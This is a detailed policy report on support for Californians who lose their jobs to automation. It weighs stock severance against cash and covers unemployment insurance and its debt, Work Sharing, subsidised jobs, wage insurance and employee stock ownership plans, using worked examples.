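Large technology companies mostly pay stock as restricted stock units, or RSUs. An RSU is a promise to deliver one share on a set date if the worker still has the job then. The engineer laid off after eighteen months would forfeit 300 of her 400 promised shares, a loss of $18,000 at $60 a share.

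California law generally allows companies to cancel unvested stock when a worker's employment ends. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker had taken part of his pay as restricted stock and resigned before it vested. The California Supreme Court held that he had not earned the stock, so Citigroup did not owe it to him as unpaid wages. Under Citigroup's plan, employees dismissed without cause also lost their unvested stock, but the company returned in cash, without interest, the pay they had given up for it. An ordinary restricted stock unit (RSU) agreement has no such refund, because the worker has not visibly given up any salary for the units.

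Stock options are harder on people who leave. An option is a right to buy a share at a price the company sets when it grants the option. A laid-off worker usually keeps her vested options for only about 90 days, partly because the most favourable federal tax treatment ends three months after she leaves. Suppose she holds 1,000 vested options at $10 each in a private company whose shares an appraiser values at $40. Within three months of losing her salary, she must find $10,000 to buy the shares, and perhaps more for tax on the $30,000 gain. She may be unable to sell any of the shares to raise the money. If she lets the options expire, she loses the whole gain.

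California already requires companies that rely on its usual securities exemption for employee stock plans to let departing workers exercise vested options for at least 30 days after they leave, unless they were dismissed for cause. The rule is modest and doesn't cover unvested stock. Still, the state has regulated departing workers' equity for years, and lengthening the exercise period would cost companies far less than making them issue new shares.

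Some employers voluntarily give laid-off workers more than their contracts require. In February 2026 the payments company Block, headed by Jack Dorsey, cut about 4,000 of its 10,000 jobs. According to Fortune (2026), the people who left received 20 weeks' base salary plus a week for each year of service, six months of healthcare and $5,000. Their stock also continued to vest through May, about three months after the announcement. On those terms, the support analyst with eight years' service would get 28 weeks' pay, or $56,000, plus the $5,000 and any stock that vested by the end of May.

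The value of the extra vesting depended on each person's schedule. If the engineer's shares vested once a year, three more months would have brought her from 18 months of service to 21, and she would have received no more shares. If they vested quarterly, she would have received 25 more shares, worth $1,500.

Google used a similar approach in January 2023, when it brought forward at least 16 weeks of vesting for the American staff it laid off. Airbnb had gone further in May 2020 by waiving the rule that new hires must stay a year before any stock vests, so that everyone who left would own some shares. Airbnb was still private, so its former employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange before it listed that December.

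Senior executives often negotiate early vesting in their contracts, typically in case another company buys their employer and dismisses them. Few other employees can get this on their own, but a union might. As Rosenquist and colleagues point out, federal law requires unionised employers to bargain over how automation affects workers, including their compensation. A union could ask for early vesting in those talks without a new California law.

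### Twelve weeks' pay in shares

A mandate could also give shares to people who never had any. Suppose a law entitled the analyst, who earns $2,000 a week, to twelve weeks' pay in stock. That is $24,000, the amount she would get in cash under New Jersey's formula if her employer gave short notice. At $60 a share, she would receive 400 shares.

The tax authorities would treat the shares as wages on the day she received them. Employers usually withhold federal income tax at 22% from payments outside regular pay, and her Social Security and Medicare contributions would take another 7.65%. California's withholding rate is 10.23% for bonuses and stock options but 6.6% for severance, so the state would have to decide which rate applied. Withholding would total $9,571 at the higher rate, or about 160 of her 400 shares, and $8,700 at the lower rate, or 145 shares. Her final tax bill would depend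 on her income for the year, and could be smaller if she stayed out of work for long.

If the company withholds 160 shares to cover the tax, she keeps 240. Their value then moves with the market.

| Share price when she sells | Value of all 400 shares | Value of the 240 she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $12,000 | $7,200 |
| $60 | $24,000 | $14,400 |
| $120 | $48,000 | $28,800 |

A fall in the price after delivery does not reduce the tax on her wages. If the company took the $9,571 from her final pay instead and she held all 400 shares while the price halved, the tax would equal about 80% of the shares' remaining value. She could claim a $12,000 capital loss when she sold, but federal law lets her deduct only $3,000 of it a year from ordinary income, so using it up would take four years if she had no investment gains to offset.

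The dilution would be tiny for a large company but noticeable to investors in a small one. A company worth $10 billion at $60 a share has about 166.7 million shares. Giving 400 shares each to 100 workers would add 40,000 shares, worth $2.4 million, and increase the total by 0.024%. An investor who owned 1% before would own 0.99976% afterwards. At a company worth $50 million, issuing the same $2.4 million of stock would increase the number of shares by 4.8%.

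### Would stock help someone who has just lost a job?

Supporters want workers to benefit if automation makes their former employer more valuable. The Office of Governor Newsom described one aim of the order as "ensuring workers share in the gains created by AI-driven productivity". Cash severance is a fixed amount, whereas a shareholder benefits if the company later does well. Stock might also make workers more willing to cooperate with automation. An analyst who knows which customer problems software could handle has little reason to tell her manager if doing so could get her laid off.

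But 400 shares are a very small claim on those gains. When Block announced its cuts, its share price rose more than 24% in after-hours trading, according to TechSpot. If the $10 billion company's shares rose by 24%, its shareholders would gain $2.4 billion. The 100 laid-off workers would together gain $576,000 of that, or $5,760 each before tax. The share price would have to rise from $60 to $260 for the analyst's 400 shares to be worth one year of her old salary, so she seems unlikely to volunteer for redundancy to get them.

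Her employer may also keep little of the gain from automating her job. If it rents the software, the supplier takes part of the saving. If competitors rent the same software, much of the rest may go to customers through lower prices. Shares in the employer would then give her little of the gain from AI, which is one reason some people prefer stakes in broader funds.

If companies had to give laid-off workers stock, its price could change sharply at about the time workers received it. Cassera, a Harvard law student writing for the labour blog OnLabor, reported that shares in Intuit, the Californian company behind TurboTax, fell about 20% on 21 May 2026, the day Newsom signed the order. Intuit had announced slower TurboTax revenue than investors expected, along with a plan to cut roughly 3,000 jobs and put the savings into AI products. Stock worth $24,000 before the fall would have been worth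 about $19,200 after it. This does not show that the layoffs caused the fall, since the disappointing revenue news also revived investors' fears that AI would damage the tax-filing business. Block's shares rose sharply on news of its own layoffs.

Laid-off workers are also badly placed to take that risk. A declining company is more likely to cut jobs, and its share price is more likely to fall, so stock severance can lose value just when more people need it. At the end of 2000, employees of the energy company Enron held about 60% of their main retirement savings plan in Enron shares. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 and laid off about 4,000 people the next day, when its shares were almost worthless. Four hundred shares would be a much smaller exposure, but they could be most of what a worker without other savings has.

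Giving workers shares also costs the company cash. When an employer withholds shares for tax, it pays the authorities their value in cash, which would be about $957,000 for 100 workers like the analyst. The employer's own payroll contributions add $184,000, so giving away $2.4 million of stock would take $1.14 million in cash. The company could avoid most of this by having a broker sell 160 of each worker's shares to cover the tax. Buying back 40,000 shares to prevent dilution would cost $2.4 million, as much as cash severance.

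Issuing shares also counts as an expense in the accounts. According to Stocktwits' *Jack Dorsey’s Block To Lay Off Nearly Half of Its 10,000 people*, Block estimated that its layoffs would bring charges of $450 million to $500 million. Most of that was cash for notice, severance and benefits, but it also included non-cash costs from the vesting of share awards. Those awards leave existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

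The no-cash argument is most persuasive for a young company that is running out of money. It may be unable to pay the analyst $24,000 in cash, and 400 shares are better than nothing. But she is least likely to be able to sell shares in this kind of company, and the company may not survive the year.

A laid-off worker cannot pay rent with shares she is unable to sell. The Austrian and Norwegian studies of severance suggest that many people hurry back to work because they are short of cash, and such shares would not relieve that shortage. Shares she can sell on the first day are almost cash, but she has to open a brokerage account and bear the risk until the sale goes through. Cash is therefore the better safety net. Stock makes more sense as an addition to a decent cash payment, or as something the worker may choose in place of part of it.

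### Choices in drafting a mandate

Legislators could require early vesting, new shares or both. Full early vesting would give the engineer her 300 lost shares, worth $18,000. A milder rule would credit her for the six months she had worked towards her second instalment, giving her 50 shares, worth $3,000. Neither rule would give anything to a warehouse clerk whose employer never granted him stock. Early vesting therefore mostly helps people who were already well paid, and employers could limit its cost by granting less stock. New shares would reach the clerk too, but would cost the company more.

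A formula based on weeks of pay gives the largest stakes to the highest earners. Granting one week's pay per year of service would give the analyst $16,000 of stock, or 266 shares and a small cash remainder. A law could instead give every displaced worker the same amount. That would do more for the clerk, but it would not account for the engineer's larger loss of income.

The date used to value the shares could change the payout by thousands of dollars. If the law used the closing price before the layoff announcement, the analyst would receive 400 shares at $60. If the price then rose 24% to $74.40, they would be worth $29,760. If the law used the price after the announcement, she would get only 322 shares and a little cash, for the intended total of $24,000. If the price instead fell 20% to $48, the later date would be better for her, because she would get 500 shares worth $24,000 rather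 than 400 worth $19,200. Using an average price over, say, the previous 30 trading days would make it harder for a company to time the announcement to its advantage, but would not protect the worker from a drop on the day of the announcement.

A holding period would keep former workers invested long enough to benefit if automation raises the share price, but it would also stop the analyst from using the money when she needs it. It would not postpone the tax either. Federal law values fully vested shares without a discount for temporary limits on selling them, so she would owe tax on $24,000 of stock that she could not yet sell. After Enron, Congress gave workers more freedom to sell employer stock in their retirement plans. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 lets workers in most plans that hold a listed employer's stock move their money out of it, though they need three years' service to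 move the employer's own contributions. A state that required laid-off workers to keep their old employer's shares would have to explain why they should have less freedom to sell than current employees have in these plans.

Some employers have no shares to give. The University of California, one of the state's largest employers, has no shareholders. A non-profit hospital has no owners and cannot legally distribute profits to private individuals. A restaurant might be a partnership, where each partner has to file complicated tax returns and sometimes owes tax on profits they never receive in cash. If the law exempted all of these employers, two analysts doing the same job would have different rights depending on where they worked. If it required these employers to pay cash instead, legislators would need a cash formula anyway, and might see little reason not to use it for everyone.

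Shares in private companies have no public price. Many of these companies commission an appraisal once a year for tax purposes. If a company lays people off in November, its January appraisal may be far too high, and workers would then receive too few shares. The law could allow "phantom stock", a promise to pay cash later based on what the shares turn out to be worth. The worker wouldn't have to find a buyer, but she would be an ordinary creditor if the company went bankrupt before paying. Subsidiaries pose another problem. The Californian subsidiary of a Japanese group could give the analyst its own shares, which nobody trades, or try to persuade its parent company in Tokyo to provide shares in the parent.

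### Securities rules

Under federal law, a company that offers shares must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. Listed companies can register easily using Form S-8, a short form for employee stock plans. They would do best to grant the shares before a worker's last day, because the rules are simplest for current employees.

Private companies mostly rely on an exemption called Rule 701. In any twelve months it covers sales of up to $1 million, 15% of the company's assets or 15% of the outstanding shares in that class, whichever is greatest. A company that sells more than $10 million of securities this way in a year must also give the recipients its financial statements and a description of the risks. The $50 million company could issue $2.4 million of stock severance within the 15% limit if it had not already used too much of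 that limit for grants to other staff. Rule 701 covers a former employee only if she worked for the company when it made the offer. Resale of the shares is also restricted, and many private companies' own rules let them block a sale or buy the shares first.

A mandated grant might not be a "sale". SEC staff have long held that a company need not register free stock bonuses given to a broad group of employees, because the employees provide nothing specific in return. A worker who got 400 shares only because a statute required it would be in a similar position. If the employer made her sign away her right to sue to get the shares, she would be giving up something of value, and the argument would be weaker.

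The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq generally require listed companies to hold a shareholder vote on plans that pay staff in stock. A company might therefore have to wait for a vote if its approved plan had run out of shares or did not allow grants to laid-off workers. If the analyst learned unpublished sales figures in her last week, insider-trading law could also prevent her from selling her stock until the company released the figures.

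### The law of the state of incorporation

Many companies headquartered in California are incorporated in Delaware. American courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, including the issue of shares. Under Delaware law, the board decides whether to issue stock and what the company must receive for it. The board cannot issue more shares than the company's charter authorises unless the charter is changed, which usually takes a shareholder vote. Forty thousand shares would rarely come near that limit. It is harder to say whether California can order a Delaware company's board to issue any.

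California has tried before to apply parts of its corporate law to companies incorporated elsewhere. In *VantagePoint Venture Partners v. Examen* (2005), an investor relied on a California statute of this kind to demand a separate vote on a merger, but Delaware's Supreme Court held that only Delaware law governed the vote.

California could answer that stock severance is employment law, like the minimum wage, and applies to anyone who employs people in the state. That is a good argument for making a Delaware company pay the analyst $24,000, but a weaker one for requiring it to pay in newly issued shares. Legislators could avoid much of the conflict by letting the company choose whether to issue shares, buy them on the market or pay the same value in cash.

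Paying cash would also help with ERISA. Compared with a scheme for tracking former workers' shares through years of holding periods, a one-off payment looks more like the severance that the Supreme Court allowed Maine to require.

### Claims over property and contracts

Companies could also argue that the state was taking private property without the compensation that the US Constitution requires. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for raisin growers whom the federal government had ordered to hand over part of their crop. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it ruled against a California regulation that gave union organisers access to farms. In both cases the Court treated the measure as a taking without weighing the owner's financial loss, so a company would have some basis for arguing that even 0.024% dilution is a taking.

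Unlike a grower who hands over raisins, however, a company that issues 400 new shares has the same cash, buildings and software as before. The loss falls on the shareholders, who now own a slightly smaller fraction of the company and might not be able to sue over that themselves. During the 2008 financial crisis the US government took a stake of nearly 80% in the insurer AIG as a condition of rescuing it, and a large shareholder, Starr International, sued over the dilution. A federal appeals court held in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, which had decided not to pursue it.

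The Supreme Court has usually been more tolerant of laws that make employers pay money. In *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), it upheld a federal law that charged employers for leaving a pension plan they shared with other companies. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it ruled for a company that Congress had required to pay for retired miners' healthcare decades after the company left the coal business. A California law would be safer if it applied only to future layoffs and let companies pay in cash.

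Early vesting raises a separate problem because the Constitution also limits state laws that impair existing contracts. Under the engineer's award agreement, unvested units lapse when she leaves. If a new law cancelled that term in existing agreements, companies could argue that they had granted awards like her 400 shares on the understanding that some workers would never collect them all. The state would then have to show that the law pursued a legitimate public purpose in a reasonable way. Applying the rule only to grants made after the law took effect would largely remove the objection, but the engineer would still lose her 300 shares.

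California could also attach the condition to financial incentives that companies seek from the state. The Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development already negotiates tax credits with businesses that promise to create jobs in California. With the Legislature's approval, it could offer better terms to companies that agreed to vest stock early for anyone they later laid off. Because companies could turn down the credit, a claim that the state had seized their property would be much harder to win. Workers at companies that declined would get only what their contracts already provided.

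## What income support follows a layoff, and what would the order expand?

Unlike severance and company stock, unemployment insurance does not depend mostly on what an employer has promised. For many laid-off Californians, it is the only regular income after the last pay cheque. The support analyst who earned $2,000 a week would receive $450 a week, or 22.5% of her old pay, for up to 26 weeks.

In his order, Newsom directed the Labor Agency to two smaller programmes, subsidised employment and Work Sharing, and did not ask anyone to raise that amount. He mentioned "Unemployment Insurance" only when telling EDD what data to use for its dashboard on AI and jobs. The agency could still take up the main benefit under his request for ideas on "strengthening existing programs".

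### Who qualifies, and for how much

A claimant must have lost her job through no fault of her own, be able to work, and keep looking for work. Every two weeks she answers EDD's questions to show that she is still unemployed. The system does not cover self-employed people, so a freelance translator who loses her clients to software gets no benefits.

She also needs some recent earnings. EDD normally looks at the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, so a claim made in December 2026 depends on pay from July 2025 to June 2026. Earning $1,300 in any one of those quarters is enough. A worker who earned between $900 and $1,300 in her best quarter can still qualify if her total for all four was at least 1.25 times that amount.

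The weekly benefit is half of what the worker earned per week in her highest-earning quarter, up to $450. The analyst would get $1,000 without that cap. The state's page *Employment Development Department (EDD)* still gave the range as $40 to $450 in September 2026. Benefits still last at most 26 weeks, and people with short or irregular work histories can run out after as few as 14.

| Old weekly pay | Weekly benefit | Share of pay replaced | Total over 26 weeks |
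|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $300 | 50% | $7,800 |
| $900 | $450 | 50% | $11,700 |
| $1,500 | $450 | 30% | $11,700 |
| $2,000 | $450 | 22.5% | $11,700 |
| $3,000 | $450 | 15% | $11,700 |

The Legislature set the $450 maximum in a 2001 law. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fixing Unemployment Insurance* (2024), the maximum would have been $765 by late 2024 if it had kept up with inflation. That would replace 38% of the analyst's pay. The share of California's workers who earned too much for the benefit to replace half their wages rose from about 30% when the current benefit levels took effect to about 50% by 2024. Programmers, analysts and the others most often mentioned in discussions of AI and office work are mostly in that group.

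The Legislative Analyst's Office found that about 40% of unemployed Californians receive unemployment benefits, a higher share than in most states. Some of the rest quit their jobs or didn't earn enough to qualify. Others are eligible but don't apply because they think they are ineligible or expect to find work soon. Employers have a reason not to correct workers who wrongly think they are ineligible, because a company's tax rate can rise when its former workers collect benefits. Research in Washington State, which has a similar system, found that fewer people apply when their former employer regularly contests claims.

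### Who pays, and the debt to Washington

Employers fund the benefit through a payroll tax that averages 3.5% of the first $7,000 each worker earns in a year, or $245 a year for each worker. At that rate, an employer would take almost 48 years to pay in the $11,700 the analyst could draw in six months.

The tax applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, so it takes a larger share of payroll for low-wage jobs. The Legislative Analyst's Office compared ten data scientists earning $150,000 each with ten minimum-wage workers earning $34,000 each. At a 3% rate, an employer would owe $2,100 a year for either group, which is 0.14% of payroll for the data scientists and 0.62% for the minimum-wage workers. Newsom's complaint that payroll taxes penalise jobs therefore applies more to cashiers than to programmers, but even for cashiers the tax is too small to determine whether a shop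 installs a self-checkout machine.

The fund has been in debt since 2020. It entered the pandemic with about $3 billion, paid out $24 billion in benefits that year, and borrowed the difference from the federal government. *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026), by the taxpayers' group CalTax, reports that California owed $21.7 billion at the end of 2025 and that EDD's latest forecast was $22 billion for the end of 2026. Of the 22 states that borrowed during the pandemic, only California has not repaid, according to CalTax.

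The federal government recovers the loan by charging employers an extra tax, which rises by $21 per worker for each year the loan remains unpaid. The tax reached $84 per worker for 2025 and would be $105 for 2026. EDD's annual figures for what employers have paid because of the debt add up to about $2.4 billion through 2025. CalTax writes that they have already paid $5.97 billion, but that total includes $3.6 billion that EDD was projecting for 2026 and 2027.

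The state cannot use employers' contributions to pay the interest, so taxpayers pay it. In May 2026 the California Department of Finance's *Amendment to and Addition of Various Budget Bill Items* put the next interest payment at $668.3 million. That would pay about 57,000 people the maximum benefit for 26 weeks.

AI does not seem to have added much to the cost of unemployment benefits so far. CBS News' *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* (2026) reported that the state's new tracker showed no statewide rise in claims from occupations highly exposed to AI. But even without such a rise, the unemployment fund was already running deficits while the economy was growing. The Legislative Analyst's Office considers even small benefit increases unworkable until the Legislature changes how the state finances them.

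It proposed taxing the first $46,800 of each worker's pay at about 1.9%, enough to cover today's benefits and build a reserve. The analyst's employer would pay $889 a year for her instead of $245, plus its share of the cost of refinancing the loan. Raising her benefit above $450 a week would cost extra.

Another part of the proposal, more directly relevant to automation, would set each employer's rate by whether its workforce was growing or shrinking, instead of by the benefits its former workers had claimed. A company that cut a tenth of its staff would pay a higher rate even if every laid-off worker found a new job the next day, and it would gain nothing by contesting their claims. The state would not have to determine whether AI had caused the cuts. But a furniture maker losing customers would also pay the higher rate, when it could least afford it.

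### Severance comes on top

In California, severance does not reduce unemployment benefits. EDD's *Total and Partial Unemployment TPU 460.35*, a guide for the staff who decide claims, traces the rule to *Powell and Byrd v. California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board* (1965), in which the state's Supreme Court held that severance supplements unemployment benefits and is not wages. The rule still applies when the payments are spread over several months. In a 1980 case, the car company Citroën had closed its Los Angeles operation and paid severance at regular intervals to workers who signed a release. Citroën lost its argument that it had meant the payments to replace unemployment benefits rather than supplement them.

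The analyst could therefore take 32 weeks' severance on the terms Meta offered in 2022 and claim $450 a week in benefits as soon as her job ended. Under a minimum like New Jersey's, she would have $16,000 in severance and up to $11,700 in benefits over 26 weeks. Together, they would provide up to $27,700, or 53% of what she would have earned in that time.

Shares that a company gives out under a general layoff plan would probably pass the same test, since the court looked at a payment's purpose and ignored its label. But EDD's guide discusses only money.

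EDD treats pay in lieu of notice, by contrast, as wages. If a company's policy entitles workers to three weeks' notice or three weeks' pay, benefits begin only after the three weeks are over. EDD's *Total and Partial Unemployment TPU 460.37* describes an employer that called such a payment "severance pay in lieu of advance notice", but the appeals board still counted it as wages. An employer that keeps people on the payroll through the 60-day notice period also delays their claims, because they are still receiving wages.

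Under a law that took effect at the start of 2002, back pay for a missed layoff notice does not delay unemployment benefits. The wording EDD quotes mentions only the federal WARN Act, so it does not expressly cover workers who are owed back pay under Cal-WARN alone, as can happen at an employer with 80 staff.

### How Work Sharing divides a cut in hours

California started Work Sharing in 1978, when it expected large public-sector layoffs after voters approved Proposition 13, which limited property taxes. Those layoffs never came, but private employers used the programme.

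Suppose the analyst's department has 100 people and its workload falls by a fifth. The company could lay off 20 of them. To use Work Sharing instead, it applies to EDD, lists everyone who will take part and estimates how many layoffs the plan will avoid. If the workers have a union, the union must agree and sign. Temporary staff, seasonal staff and corporate officers cannot take part.

After EDD approves the plan, all 100 people move to a four-day week and claim benefits. They do not have to look for other work. The company must maintain their health and retirement benefits, or at least provide them on the same terms as for colleagues outside the plan. EDD pays each worker a share of the full unemployment benefit equal to the percentage cut in their wages, rounded to the nearest 5% under the State of California's *Unemployment Insurance Code*.

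When the analyst loses one day of work a week under a Work Sharing plan, her weekly wages fall from $2,000 to $1,600. EDD adds 20% of her $450 weekly benefit, or $90, so her income is $1,690, 84.5% of what it was. A colleague who earned $1,000 would get $800 in wages and the same $90, or 89% of her earlier income. Without the plan, neither would get any benefit for the lost day, because EDD subtracts three quarters of a worker's wages from the weekly benefit when it calculates ordinary partial unemployment benefits. Anyone earning $600 a week or more therefore receives nothing.

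Under Work Sharing, nobody in the department has to live on $450 a week, but the program may cost the unemployment fund more than layoffs would. Paying 100 people $90 each costs $9,000 a week, the same as paying 20 laid-off people $450 each, but some of those 20 would not claim benefits and others would soon find new jobs. The employer also keeps paying for health insurance for 100 people instead of 80.

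### How few employers use it

Newsom called the programme underused but gave no figure. The best count of employers is from the pandemic. CalMatters reported in November 2020 that 8,924 had applied since March and that EDD had approved 8,056 of them. Unemployment was 11% at the time, and the federal government was paying for all of the benefits. If 90% of applicants are approved, the main problem is that so few employers apply.

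Use is also low in other states with similar programmes. Equitable Growth's *Making Short-Time Compensation work for the low-wage service sector* (2022) found that short-time compensation claims rarely make up more than 1% of all unemployment claims in the United States, though in some states the share has exceeded 40% in individual months of a recession. In California, use is lowest among disadvantaged workers, according to UCSF's *Keeping vulnerable Californians in jobs*.

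Many employers have never heard of the programme, so the awareness plan that Newsom requested could help. EDD already runs webinars for employers and lets them apply online and, since July 2026, manage appeals there too. But publicity will not persuade a company that would rather have 80 full-time employees than 100 on four days a week.

Rodriguez, Segal and Von Wachter (2022), in *Short-Time Compensation in the U.S. and California from 2000 to 2022*, followed Californians who claimed benefits in three downturns. Those on Work Sharing mostly stayed with their employers and had only small, temporary earnings losses, while people who claimed full unemployment benefits often spent long periods out of work. The programme may not be the cause of much of this gap, because companies are more likely to use it for workers they want to keep.

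Studies in France and Switzerland handle that problem better. The French study used differences in how quickly local offices approved applications, and the Swiss study compared employers that were approved with employers that were rejected. Rodriguez and colleagues report that both studies found the subsidy saved jobs and helped companies survive. But most of the companies in these studies had lost business, and few had found a cheaper way to do the same work.

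### When the work is not coming back

Work Sharing makes the most sense when the lost hours will return. A hotel that cuts its receptionists to four days a week during a bad winter avoids recruiting and training new ones in the spring. The receptionists keep their jobs, and the public pays a little to prevent a costly layoff.

Now suppose that software permanently takes over a fifth of the analysts' work. When the one-year plan ends, there will still be only enough work for 80 people. The company must then lay off 20 analysts, renew the plan, or pay all 100 for four days a week indefinitely. Meanwhile, the subsidy has encouraged analysts to stay in a shrinking occupation when they might have been looking for a better one.

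EDD's rules are also an obstacle. A company that automates may be producing more than ever, so it could fail the requirement that its business has fallen. EDD also bars employers from using the programme "as a transition to a layoff". An employer that admitted the work was gone for good would have trouble meeting that condition.

Italy's scheme has covered companies with lasting problems, including some that were going bankrupt or reorganising. Giupponi and Landais found that workers on it still lost earnings in the medium term but did better than comparable people who had lost their jobs.

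Work Sharing may still make sense when AI takes over tasks. If 12% of the analysts leave voluntarily each year and the company does not replace them, the department will shrink from 100 to 80 in about 21 months. Two one-year plans would cover that period, and nobody would have to lose a job. The analysts could also use the free day for approved training. If many companies are cutting the same kind of job at once, spreading the cuts over two years means fewer people compete for each vacancy.

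Employers may also misjudge what the software can do. If a company lays off 20 analysts and finds six months later that customers are unhappy, it must recruit again, whereas a company that cut everybody's hours can restore the hours. California could allow this use by accepting plans that reduce staff through voluntary departures, perhaps with a two-year limit and a ban on layoffs in the meantime. The state may well prefer paying for an orderly reduction in jobs to paying for an abrupt one.

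### Temporary jobs with subsidised wages

Newsom named temporary subsidised employment, which is for people who are out of work. CalMatters correctly described it as "subsidized employment" for displaced workers. SiliconANGLE's *California to explore possible subsidies for companies that don't replace workers* (2026) said agencies would consider subsidies for companies that keep workers instead of replacing them with machines, but no paragraph of the order proposes this. A call centre that kept all its staff and bought no software would get no subsidy. Work Sharing is slightly closer to SiliconANGLE's description, but it pays the workers and requires the employer to cut their hours first.

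Newsom's example, "CalWORKs/JobsNOW", is for people already on public aid. The analyst cannot get CalWORKs if she has no children. If she has two, the county would count her unemployment benefit of about $1,950 a month as income, and that is more than the largest CalWORKs grant for a family of three, so she would probably have to use up her unemployment insurance before she qualified. Adults can usually receive CalWORKs cash aid for no more than 60 months in their lives.

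Counties run the subsidised jobs and pay for them largely with state and federal welfare money. JobsNOW can subsidise six months of full-time work. At California's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90 an hour, that would cost $17,576 in wages, 50% more than the most unemployment insurance would pay over the same period. The worker would earn $676 a week, about a third of the analyst's old salary.

Researchers have run many randomised trials to test whether subsidised jobs like these help workers after the subsidy ends, which is the main thing to know before expanding them. One of the earliest, the National Supported Work Demonstration of the 1970s, offered 12 to 18 months of closely supervised work to long-term welfare recipients, former prisoners, people with a history of drug addiction and young people who had left school early. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training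 Programs*, estimated that the programme raised the earnings of women on welfare by about $850 in 1979, after their subsidised jobs had ended. Couch (1992), in *New Evidence on the Long-Term Effects of Employment Training Programs*, found that these women still earned more than the comparison group years later, but that the young people had no lasting gain.

In a more recent trial, Los Angeles County randomly assigned CalWORKs recipients to three groups. The first could get fully subsidised jobs with public agencies or non-profits for up to six months. The second could get jobs with private companies, which received a full subsidy at first and a partial one later. The third received the county's ordinary services. Anderson, Farrell, Glosser and colleagues (2019) reported in *Testing Two Subsidized Employment Models for TANF Recipients* that both kinds of subsidised job raised employment and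 earnings in the first year, but most of the advantage later faded.

*Can Subsidized Employment Programs Help Disadvantaged Job Seekers?* (Cummings and Bloom, 2020) reviewed 13 programmes. Most raised earnings while the subsidised jobs lasted, but only some had effects that continued afterwards. Temporary jobs like these often don't lead to new careers, but they are still worthwhile for people who would otherwise have no income, and the work may be useful to the public.

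These trials also enrolled people whom employers were reluctant to hire, many of them with little work experience. The analyst has eight years of experience, but fewer companies now want her skills, and six months at the minimum wage would not change that. A subsidy might help her more if it paid part of her salary while an employer trained her for a different occupation, but that program would share little with JobsNOW besides the subsidy.

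### Topping up a lower wage

Many displaced workers find another job fairly soon but earn less in it. Unemployment insurance stops when they start full-time work, however large the drop in pay. Wage insurance is meant for these workers and pays part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. Newsom did not name it in the order, though the Labor Agency could have included it in a review of safety-net policies.

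The United States has tried wage insurance for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Under the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job, earning no more than $50,000 a year, could receive half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. The programme stopped accepting newly affected groups of workers in July 2022, when Congress let its authorisation lapse.

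Suppose the analyst moves to a job that pays $1,500 a week. A payment of half her $500 loss would bring her to $1,750 a week until the $10,000 ran out after 40 weeks. Under the actual rules she would have received nothing, because she is 40 and the new job pays $78,000 a year. A California version for office workers would need a higher salary limit, and the state would have to decide whether people in their thirties and forties need the help.

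Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age rule to measure the federal programme's effects. They compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under it. The two groups should have had similar prospects, but only the older one could get wage insurance. In the first two years, eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points. The gap later closed, but eligible workers' total earnings over four years were more than $18,000 higher, mainly because they had gone back to work sooner. The researchers concluded that the programme paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower spending on other benefits.

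This is a much better result than the subsidised jobs achieved, and it also differs from the effect of severance. The Austrian and Norwegian studies found that a lump sum lets people search longer for work. Wage insurance pays people only once they have found a job. That helps someone who is holding out for an old salary that no employer will pay any longer, though it could also push her into a job she would have been right to refuse.

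An earlier Canadian experiment, the Earnings Supplement Project, was less encouraging. In the 1990s it offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within about six months. Bloom, Schwartz, Lui-Gurr and colleagues (1999), in *Testing a Re-employment Incentive for Displaced Workers*, found that the offer raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points and barely reduced the use of unemployment benefits. The Canadian workers were of all ages, while the American estimate applies to people close to 50, who often have more trouble finding a new employer, so a Californian scheme for younger office workers might perform more like the Canadian one.

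Wage insurance would also need its own funding, because federal law largely restricts the taxes in a state's unemployment fund to unemployment benefits, and California's fund is $22 billion in debt. If 10,000 people a year each drew the full $10,000, wage insurance would cost $100 million, or about 15% of the interest the state is due to pay on that debt.

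## What would wider ownership of companies do for workers who lose their jobs?

Severance, unemployment benefits and wage insurance pay people because they lost a job, but people could receive an ownership stake without losing one. A company could give workers stock while they still work there, or a government could give every resident a share in a public fund. A company could also give workers stock as it dismisses them, but cash would serve most of them better.

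Neither of the last two ideas would give the support analyst enough to live on in the months after a layoff. An employee-owned company might owe her tens of thousands of dollars, but it could lawfully make her wait more than six years for the first payment. A fund for all residents would pay her no more than her neighbours who still have jobs, and California would need almost $1 trillion in the fund to pay everyone $1,000 a year.

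### What a laid-off employee-owner takes with her

Paragraph 10 of the order asks two state offices to look at "worker ownership models" without naming any. Three are common in the United States.

An employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, is a retirement plan that holds shares in the employer. The company sets up a trust, which usually borrows money to buy shares from an owner who wants to sell. The company pays into the trust each year, and as the trust repays the loan, it moves shares into workers' individual accounts, normally in proportion to pay. Workers usually put in no money of their own.

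Suppose the analyst's employer had an ESOP and credited her each year with shares worth 6% of her pay. If the share price stayed constant, she would have $49,920 in shares after eight years (8 × $6,240), about three times her severance under New Jersey's formula.

Federal law generally lets the company wait until the sixth plan year after the one in which it laid her off, and then pay in instalments over five years. If she lost her job in March 2027 and the plan ran on calendar years, her first instalment of $9,984 could arrive as late as December 2033. The company can wait longer to pay for shares that the trust bought with a loan it is still repaying. Many companies pay sooner than the law requires.

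Congress designed ESOPs for retirement, so spending the money early is expensive. The analyst could move each payment into another retirement account without paying tax. If she spent it at 46, she would owe income tax plus penalties of 10% to the federal government and 2.5% to California. The penalties alone would total $1,248 on each $9,984 payment.

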